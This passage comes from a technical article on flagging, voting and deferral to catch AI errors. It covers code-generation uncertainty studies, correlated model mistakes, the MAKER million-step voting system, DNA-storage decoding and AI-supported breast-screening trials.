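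The paper's claim that the method has no false positives applies to tasks, not to individual programs. If nine of ten programs are right and one is wrong, their disagreement shows that the model can fail on the task. But a program picked at random from the ten would be right 90 percent of the time, so flagging it would usually be a mistake. The share of flagged programs that are wrong, which is what matters to a checker, can therefore be well below 100 percent. The method also misses errors. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, 19 percent of outputs were wrong even when the ten programs showed no disagreement, compared with 30 percent overall.

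Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, generated 100 programs per task, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku. Their system returned a program only if enough of the 100 behaved identically. On 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict threshold cut the error rate from about 65 percent to 2 percent, and the system still answered 37 percent of the tasks. Their figures imply that the most common program was wrong on about 77 percent of the flagged tasks, well above the break-even point for standard decoding.

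With a stricter threshold, the system made no errors but answered only 33 tasks. Even if Ravuri and Amarasinghe had fixed that threshold in advance, 33 correct answers would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 8.7 percent. They chose the thresholds on the same tasks they reported results for, so the error rate on new tasks could be higher.

Zhou and colleagues report flag precision directly. They counted a flag as right if a model had more than a 20 percent chance of failing a task in all of three attempts. The table gives the results for the model Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

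| How the system decides to flag | Flag precision |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 22% |
| Groups of programs with the same behaviour | 44% |
| The same, after removing faulty test inputs | 73% |

Judging by other figures in the paper, about 18 percent of these tasks deserved a flag, so perplexity did little better than random flagging. Faulty test inputs matter because two good programs can handle a meaningless input differently. If the task is to find a term in a number sequence, for example, one program may report an error for a negative position and another may return zero. The difference looks like uncertainty, although both programs do the job. The 73 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only about seven flags per test run.

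### Mistakes made with confidence

Grouping programs correctly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, looked at easy problems on which at least three of a model's six programs were wrong. On 31 percent of these problems for one model and 49 percent for another, at least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour. The six programs then disagreed little or not at all, as they would if they were correct.

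Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced their system's remaining confident mistakes to misunderstandings of the task. On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the 2 percent threshold, all because of unclear instructions. After they added one clarifying sentence to each task, the model solved all four. When such mistakes turn up in an audit, improving the instructions may help more than changing the threshold.

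The problem also occurs outside code. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that give wrong answers with high confidence even though they can produce the right ones, and that repeat the same mistakes in different settings. *HACK* (2025) reports such errors in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Confident errors limit the hit rate, and the AUROC can hide this. Suppose two thirds of the errors have more doubtful scores than every correct answer, while the other third have the same distribution of scores as the correct answers. The AUROC is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83, which looks good. The first group is easy to flag, but to catch more of the remaining third, the builder has to lower the threshold, and the additional flags are no better than random ones.

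Long tasks may be even harder. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro to three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026. A second agent, based on the same model, then inspected each finished repair and estimated its chance of success.

| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Average estimate | AUROC |
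|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high, and they were similar for successful and failed repairs, so no threshold could separate the two well. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC is uncertain. For GPT-5.2 Codex, its confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, brought the estimates closer to the truth. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for successful and failed repairs, so the new instruction didn't improve the ranking. AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, but these gains were not statistically significant.

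Most of these repairs failed, so flagging all of them would still lower the distance load, just as leaving SimpleQA blank would have helped o4-mini. Better agents fail less often, so picking out individual failures matters more for them.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on an easier set of repairs, SWE-bench Verified. Failures there are mostly silent and hard to foresee, and its method for estimating confidence from past experience brought only a modest gain. Individual steps can be more predictable than whole repairs. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) has a second model read what a coding agent has written before the agent runs its next command. If the command seems likely to fail, the agent plans that step again. This reduced the share of commands that failed by 6 to 8 percentage points and token costs by 14 to 19 percent.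 A command usually fails from an immediate cause, while a finished repair can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

### When the model or the data changes

An audit result can become outdated even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a company switches to a better model and the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent. If the hit rate is still 80 percent and the false-flag rate is still 2 percent, flag precision drops from 68 to 45 percent. For a standard decoder, the flags now increase the load instead of reducing it, so the builder should flag fewer outputs or none.

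The detector's own rates can also change on unfamiliar material. Zhou and colleagues tested this by setting their thresholds on MBPP and using them on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the precision of their best method fell from 73 to 41 percent. Among the other three models, precision fell from 72 to 67 percent for one, stayed at about 92 percent for another and rose from 61 to 72 percent for the third. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so precision could change more with another language or a large software project.

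Guarantees based on held-out examples do not remove this risk, including the guarantee in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), whose method accepts as many answers as an upper confidence limit on their error rate allows. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does not assume that new questions resemble old ones. It studies systems that keep adjusting their rule for abstaining, using the partial feedback they receive during operation.

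A simpler safeguard is to continue the audit on a small scale. Suppose the normal error rate among unflagged outputs is 1 percent, and a team checks 200 of them every week. The team would normally find about two errors, and would find six or more in only about one week in 60. If the error rate rose to 3 percent, it would find six or more in slightly over half the weeks, so it would probably notice the change within two or three weeks.

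### When someone manipulates the flags

Some people stand to gain if a wrong output gets past the checker. They can suppress flags, which lowers the hit rate, or keep the checker too busy to notice the error by flooding it with harmless items that look doubtful, which raises the false-flag rate.

In the 255-symbol example with a false-flag rate of 2 percent, the average load is 20.1. Suppressing the flags on all errors would raise it to 30.3, and adding 13 false flags would raise it to 33. A code can therefore be as vulnerable to flooding with false flags as to suppression. If missing an error is as bad for a reviewer as doing 40 checks, a suppressed flag does far more harm than a false one, as long as the reviewer still has time to check everything flagged.

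Ordinary defences against manipulated inputs don't necessarily protect the flags. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that training can make an image classifier more accurate on manipulated images while making its uncertainty scores worse at ranking errors. More of the remaining mistakes can then pass the threshold. The paper proposes training the classifier to produce similar evidence for the original and manipulated versions of each image, so that small changes affect its uncertainty less. The goal is a low error rate among accepted answers on manipulated inputs, which a builder can measure by plotting a separate risk curve for those inputs.

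Learning theory also deals with flooding. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) discusses learners that face inputs chosen by an adversary and may abstain but must not make mistakes. The aim is to limit how many times the adversary can force them to abstain. For some kinds of problem, allowing a few mistakes gives a better limit.

A builder can limit how many checks any one source of inputs can use up, and can base some flags on checks that the source can't influence, such as a comparison with independent records. Random audits help against both suppressed flags and floods of false ones, because they select outputs without regard to the flags. An output whose flag was suppressed can still be audited, and a flood of false flags lowers the measured precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

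## Combining repeated outputs when some are flagged

A builder whose task contains no redundancy can create some by asking the same question several times. If a model answers a question five times, the codewords are five copies of one answer. Any two codewords differ in all five places, so this is a repetition code with a minimum distance of 5. Standard decoding is guaranteed to work while the distance load is at most 4, so a vote among the unflagged answers is always correct with two errors, one error and two flags, or four flags. With four flags, the one remaining answer decides the result.

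### Wrong answers that coincide

The limit of two errors allows for the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same. Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace five times and gets the right answer, Paris, twice. The other three answers determine whether Paris wins:

| Wrong answers | Winner | Winner if the checker ignores one "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, Nice, Lille | Paris | Paris |
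| Lyon, Lyon, Nice | Tie | Paris |
| Lyon, Lyon, Lyon | Lyon | Tie |

A flag on one wrong answer changes nothing in the first row because the wrong answers already split the vote.

If each of the five answers has an independent 40 percent chance of being right, and the wrong ones are always the same, the right answer wins the vote 32 percent of the time. If the wrong answers all differ, two right answers are enough to win, which happens 66 percent of the time. If every wrong answer is flagged and no right one is, a single right answer is enough, which happens 92 percent of the time. Perfect flags therefore add about 60 percentage points when the wrong answers are the same and 26 when they all differ.

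Poor flags can make the combined answer less accurate. When there are only two possible answers, ignoring a vote that is right 60 percent of the time discards useful evidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) tested several ways of dropping or weighting votes when a model solves each problem 512 times. The model's confidence at the beginning of a solution barely predicted whether the final answer was right, and dropping solutions on that basis lowered accuracy on average. Confidence near the end of a solution, or in its least confident passages, predicted this better.

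### How often models share mistakes

Different models can make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

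Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shared mistakes also affect a checker that uses one model to grade another, because the grader accepts a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

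Shared mistakes can make a large panel less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 voters made independent errors and were each right 75 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

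On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. So on about 14 percent of the questions, some model gave the right answer but the vote didn't select it. Flagging the wrong votes could recover some of these answers, but the flags would have to be based on something other than agreement, because the most popular answer was wrong.

Repeated answers from a single model have the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three 2025 OpenAI models, 50 per question. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows what would happen to 100 of these questions if the checker flagged every result with less than 80 percent agreement. The counts are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

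| Model | Wrong majority answers | Questions flagged | Wrong answers among them | Load without flags | Load with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 23 | 15 | 104 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 | 38 | 26 | 96 | 82 |

In both cases about two thirds of the flags were on wrong answers, but 37 of GPT-4.1's 52 mistakes went unflagged. The larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one, but it repeated itself more often, which left fewer signs of doubt. In a smaller test with Claude models, Ding found that two of them shared confident mistakes with the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

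For a checker that compares two models' answers, the important number is the share of faults the comparison can't reveal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines this as the share of pairs, among those with at least one wrong answer, in which both models give the same wrong answer. If that share is 25 percent, comparing the answers exposes the other 75 percent of faulty pairs.

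### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repeated answers to keep a language model accurate through a long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

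MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the prompt for the next step. For each step, the system collects answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, the system accepts an answer if the first three match, and otherwise asks for more.

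The success formula covers the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Exchanging right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. Apart from the *k* surplus votes, both sequences contain equal numbers of right and wrong votes, so their probabilities are in the ratio *p*^*k* to (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. This is true of every such pair, so

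chance that a step succeeds = *p*^*k* ÷ [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*]

The chance that all steps succeed is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. If 99.9 percent of votes are right, a lead of two gives only a 35 percent chance of completing the puzzle without an error, while a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The next table shows the lead needed for at least a 95 percent chance:

| Votes that are right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
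|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 75% | 16 | 32 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At 99.9 percent, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three.

This result requires small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, a model with the same error rate would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the system would hardly ever produce two matching correct answers.

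Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and a lead of three, and it completed the puzzle without a wrong move. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks when they tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go.

### Discarding an answer and asking again

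If a response is longer than about 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, MAKER discards it before the vote, which makes it an erasure, and asks the model again.

Suppose the right answer wins a step after *t* votes for one wrong alternative and *s* discarded responses. It then needed *k* + *t* votes, so the total number of responses is

*k* + 2*t* + *s*

The last two terms are the distance load. A wrong vote takes up two responses, itself and the extra right vote needed to cancel it, while a discarded response takes up only one. In a fixed panel of five, each flag leaves one fewer vote. Here the system can buy another response, so a flag costs a little money instead.

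Meyerson and colleagues estimate the average cost of a step as

cost per step ≈ *c* × *k* ÷ [*v*(2*p* − 1)]

where *c* is the price of one response, *v* is the share of responses without a flag, and *p* is the share of those that are right. Discarding 10 percent of responses, for example, raises the cost by about 11 percent if *p* and *k* stay the same.

In the paper, flagged responses of more than about 700 tokens were still right about 90 percent of the time. Only about one in ten of these flags marked a mistake, far below the one in two that a standard decoder needs. Keeping a long response would require 0.2 extra responses on average, while discarding it requires one, so discarding doesn't save any model calls.

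Discarding long responses adds little sampling, however, because they were rare. Suppose 2 in 1,000 responses are too long, and 99.9 percent of the others are right. Discarding the long ones raises the average number of responses per step from 3.007 to 3.012. If errors were independent, it would lower the chance of failing the whole puzzle, but only from about 0.18 to 0.11 percent.

The more important benefit was fewer shared errors. If 1 in 1,000 votes is wrong and errors are independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on about one of the million steps. When the researchers kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong on many more steps than independence would predict. Discarding such responses reduced the number. The researchers conclude that this may be critical in tasks with many steps.

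A single bad step can ruin the whole solution, and voting makes a bad step more likely if most of the votes are wrong. If the right answer gets only 40 percent of the votes on some step and one wrong answer gets the rest, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2 percent. If discarding doubtful responses raises the right answer's share to 90 percent, a required lead of three is enough to select it more than 99.8 percent of the time.

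Early tests gave little sign of these steps. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. Each run had about ten errors, so this result rules out the runs sharing most of their errors, but a sample of that size can easily miss a few steps in a million that go wrong repeatedly.

One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move was to place disk 2 on disk 13. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 there instead. Two of these answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different candidates, which split the wrong vote. Both were short and correctly formatted, so neither was flagged. Both positions also had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, which a simple rule check would have caught.

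### What MAKER needs

MAKER depends on several favourable features of the puzzle. The researchers divided the task into single moves beforehand and included the strategy in the prompt. The model should move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Each step therefore has exactly one right answer, and the system can compare answers character by character.

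Outputs are harder to compare in most tasks. Two good summaries of a contract could use entirely different words, and exact matching would count them as disagreeing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, but that model could also make mistakes, as it did in the experiments on computer code.

In another version, the model decides how to divide up a multiplication problem. It solved every tested product of two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of the tested products of two six-digit numbers. Each product has only one right answer, so the experiment does not show how well voting would work on tasks with several good answers.

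More votes can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes, so the samples need to differ in ways that affect its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models. In Ding's multiple-choice tests, part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so reordering them between samples would expose some false confidence.

### Using more than repetition

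When parts of a task constrain one another, a system can sometimes fill in a flagged part without asking again. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the theory of erasure decoding to groups of models that propose and check parts of a solution, counting abstentions, timeouts and unreadable messages as erasures.

Suppose a test passes only if three steps of a proof are all valid. If it passes, all three are valid, even if the agents responsible for them abstained. If it fails and two steps are already known to be valid, the third must be flawed. But if it fails while two steps are unresolved, at least one of them may be flawed, and the test doesn't show which. The theory assumes that every message that arrives is correct, so it doesn't cover confident mistakes or failures that several agents share.

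Coding can also reduce the number of repeated runs. *ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to protect a group of predictions against slow or faulty computers. The system fits a smooth curve through the inputs and takes new points on it, each a mixture of the originals. Each computer runs the same neural network on one mixture. The system then fits a curve to the outputs and reads off the predictions for the original inputs. Outputs that don't fit the curve reveal the faulty computers.

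For eight predictions, the required numbers of runs are:

| Fault to survive | Repeating each prediction | ApproxIFER |
|---|---|---|
| One missing result | 16 | 9 |
| Two missing results | 24 | 10 |
| One wrong result | 24 | 18 |
| Two wrong results | 40 | 20 |

Protecting against wrong results takes many runs to start with, but after that each additional wrong result takes two more runs, compared with one for each missing result.

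The savings reduce accuracy, because a neural network's output for a mixture of images only approximately determines its outputs for the originals. In groups of eight small photographs with one missing result, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percent across five networks. ParM, the earlier system with a parity model, reconstructs a prediction only when the original is late, whereas ApproxIFER reconstructs every prediction. Even so, ApproxIFER was up to 58 percent more accurate than ParM on larger groups. Neither system corrects the network's own mistakes.

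### Neural networks that flag symbols for a real code

Data storage in DNA uses repeated outputs, a neural network's flags and a true error-correcting code together. A machine writes a file, with redundant symbols added, as many short DNA strands made of the four chemical letters A, C, G and T. To recover the file, a sequencing machine reads each strand several times. The reads contain errors, so software combines them into one best guess per letter, much like a vote.

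*Polus* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to combine the reads and estimate the probability that each letter is wrong. A Reed–Solomon decoder first tries to decode the result without flags. If this fails, the system ranks the letters with more than a 10 percent estimated chance of being wrong as candidates for erasure. It then tries different sets of erasures until decoding succeeds and a separate checksum confirms the result.

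At a similar threshold, the network flagged only about 0.06 percent of the letters in one test, with an F1 score of about 41 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the flags' precision and hit rate, so at least one of the two was no higher than about 41 percent. The decoder can still use these imperfect flags because it doesn't have to accept all of them and can detect when a repair has succeeded.

In simulations with DNA Fountain, an existing storage method, recovering a file with the flags required 11 reads per strand instead of 18 with one type of sequencing machine, and 7 instead of 11 with another. In the first case, the code had one check symbol for every 35 data symbols. Like the ISBN, this code has a minimum distance of 2, so filling in one erasure uses all its redundancy, and only the separate checksum can reveal a further error.

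Repeated reads also share errors. A fault in the sequencing machine usually affects one read, but a fault that occurred when the DNA was made can appear in many. In one test, manufacturing faults caused 15 percent of the errors in the raw reads, but 114 of the 118 errors that remained after the network combined the reads. Flags helped with the remaining errors here, because the network ranked 102 of them among the three most doubtful positions, so the decoder could treat them as erasures.

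The system can also request new reads only where decoding fails. Ding and colleagues simulated this with 317 strands, starting from five reads of each. Their totals imply that recovering the file took about 78 additional reads per trial, compared with about 1,900 if the machine had read every strand more often. As in MAKER, repeating only the doubtful items limits the extra work.

Technion's *DNAformer* describes another system, in which a transformer reconstructs most strands quickly. A safety mechanism detects particularly noisy strands and passes them to slower, more powerful algorithms. The researchers tested the system on 3.1 megabytes of data. For 100 megabytes, they report that it is 3,200 times faster than the most accurate earlier method, with no loss of accuracy, and up to 40 percent more accurate than earlier fast methods.

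## Sending flagged items to a person or a stronger model

DNAformer passes its noisiest strands to slower algorithms because those algorithms reconstruct them better. Deferring an item is worthwhile only if the recipient is enough better at handling it to justify the extra time and resources. The first model's confidence estimates only its own chance of being right, so the decision also requires an estimate of how well the recipient would do on the same item.

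### Comparing the model with the expert

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach *learning to defer*. In one of its examples, a model looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself.

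If consulting the expert has a cost, the rule is to defer when

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the expert is wrong + cost of asking

with the cost of asking measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose a clerk can check amounts that a model has read from an invoice, and a check costs 5 percent as much as an error:

| Amount | Model is right | Clerk is right | Gain from deferring, after cost | Best choice |
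|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly printed | 95% | 97% | −3 points | Keep |
| Under an unusual heading | 80% | 95% | +10 points | Defer |
| Badly smudged | 60% | 50% | −15 points | Keep |
| Corrected by hand | 55% | 90% | +30 points | Defer |

With a confidence threshold of 70 percent, the clerk would check the last two amounts, and an average of 3.15 of the four would be right. Under the rule, the clerk would also check two amounts, but an average of 3.40 would be right. No confidence threshold can produce the best choices here, because any threshold that sends the clerk the second amount also sends the third.

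Madras and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty for rejection, as in Chow's rule, is enough if the expert does equally well on every item. They also point out that deferral can spread an expert's bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a system on past cases for which they know both the right answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and minimise

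loss = −ln *P*(right answer) − *e* × ln *P*(defer)

where *e* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards the model for deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right.

Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has a 40 percent chance, and the expert is right 90 percent of the time on such cases. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers 32 and 21 percent and "defer" 47 percent, so it defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the loss is lowest at 40, 27 and 33 percent, so the model gives the first answer.

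Training both parts together also lets the model specialise. If an expert handles one large group of cases perfectly, a simple model trained on all the cases may do badly on every group. A model trained to work with the expert can concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult. Later research, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the method to several experts, so a system could choose between a stronger model and a person.

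### Choosing between an AI system and clinicians

A hospital often can't retrain a diagnostic system it has bought. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, therefore designed CoDoC, which needs only confidence scores from the existing system. CoDoC compares these scores with the clinicians' decisions and the correct diagnoses on past cases, estimates at which scores clinicians do better than the AI, and defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. Because few past cases involve disease, it smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

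The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from the British breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The radiologists had found 67.6 percent of the cancers and raised false alarms for 3.9 percent of the women without cancer. With CoDoC, these figures were 68.3 and 3.1 percent, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

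CoDoC only chose between the AI's decision and the radiologists' recorded one, so the improvement came from that choice rather than from another kind of AI assistance. But the test was a simulation on old records. In real use, radiologists would see a different mix of cases and might read them differently.

In another test, five commercial systems checked chest X-rays from Bangladesh for signs of tuberculosis. All five did better than the radiologists, but deferring some X-rays to a radiologist still improved three of the systems. Their false-alarm rates fell by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and a radiologist read about one X-ray in three or four. A less accurate expert can therefore be useful if the expert and the AI make different mistakes.

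Deferral didn't improve the two strongest systems. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases and defer in up to ten ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the AI alone. A builder can run the same check on past cases before hiring reviewers.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested routing with real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

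*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a screening that missed them or came before they were visible.

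| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial met its main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent.

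An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how the cancers in the AI group were distributed:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

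Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7 percent of the total and contained 85 percent of the cancers found. The 85 percent figure makes the scores look better than they are, because it leaves out the cancers the radiologists missed. In earlier studies with the same software, only 45 percent of interval cancers had a score of 10.

The trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the scores and marks the radiologists saw. Using one reader instead of two explains the saved work but would not by itself find more cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group therefore probably came from the scores and marks. The AI never made a decision alone, and a score of 10 meant that cancer was likely, not that the AI was unsure.

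Other studies have considered leaving some mammograms unread. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists chose whether to use an AI system, which tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 17.6 percent higher with AI support. They calculated that it would still have been 16.7 percent higher if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, so reading those examinations added little to detection.

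A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), compared two approaches on the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second approach reduced the workload by 64 percent and found 15 percent more cancers, but it recalled 15 percent more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit.

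The threshold affects how much work a system can safely save. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two thresholds for replacing the second reader with AI. One saved 44 percent of the work and missed one cancer that routine screening had found, while the other saved 37 percent and missed none.

### From a cheap model to a stronger one

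In a *cascade*, a cheap model tries every item and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive model. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per item and gets 90 of 100 items right. It flags 15 items, including 7 of its 10 mistakes. The stronger model costs 20 cents per item and gets 12 of the 15 right. Three mistakes then remain among the flagged items and three among the others:

| System | Right answers per 100 items | Cost per 100 items |
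|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 90 | €1 |
| Cascade | 94 | €4 |
| Strong model only | 96 | €20 |

The cascade prevents four errors for an additional 3 euros, or 75 cents each. Using the strong model for everything prevents two more for another 16 euros, or 8 euros each. If an error costs between 75 cents and 8 euros, the cascade has the lowest total cost. The cheap model alone is best below that range, and the strong model alone is best above it.

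The strong model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in a cascade. If its 96 percent average held for the 15 flagged items, it would get 14.4 of them right, but flagged items tend to be harder than average for both models. A builder therefore has to test the strong model on items the cheap model has flagged.

Even a perfect second model would leave the cheap model's three unflagged errors, so this cascade could get at most 97 items right.

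### Reviewers who follow the AI's guess

A person who reviews flagged items may adopt the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed images with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 percent of the time and very experienced ones 45 percent.

Experience may offer more protection in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI sometimes falsely flagged bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 when they saw its false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times.

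In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, students interpreting medical images became 13.0 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 9.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, the AI's advice raises overall accuracy only if it is right more than about 42 percent of the time. If 68 percent of flagged answers are wrong, showing students the flagged answers would lower their accuracy by about 2.4 points.

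To limit this influence, two of the screening studies hid some of the AI's advice at first. In the Swedish trial, the radiologists read each image before turning on the AI's marks. The German system showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts shown. Those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 percent of all the cancers found in the AI group.

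Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the AI. In the Swedish trial, radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest 1 percent of risk scores unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39 percent of these women. Hernström and colleagues think this willingness to reject the AI's findings is important for keeping false alarms low.

### More flags than the staff can handle

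Suppose a system processes 10,000 items a day and flags 6 percent of them. At five minutes each, the 600 flagged items take 50 hours to review. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on this, the work requires nine people.

With only six reviewers, 168 flagged items are left over every day. After five days, 840 are waiting, which is almost two days of work for the six. Even nine reviewers would fall behind by 152 items a day if a new type of document raised the flag rate to 8 percent.

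Shorter reviews can help as much as fewer flags. The 600 items would take only 7.5 hours at 45 seconds each, the time reported for the invoice system with a reviewer. A flag that points to the doubtful amount and the relevant part of the document can save the reviewer from searching for them.

When there are still too many flags, reviewers should start with the items where a check prevents the most harm. For checks that take equally long,

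value of a check = (chance that the model is wrong − chance that the reviewer is wrong) × cost of an error

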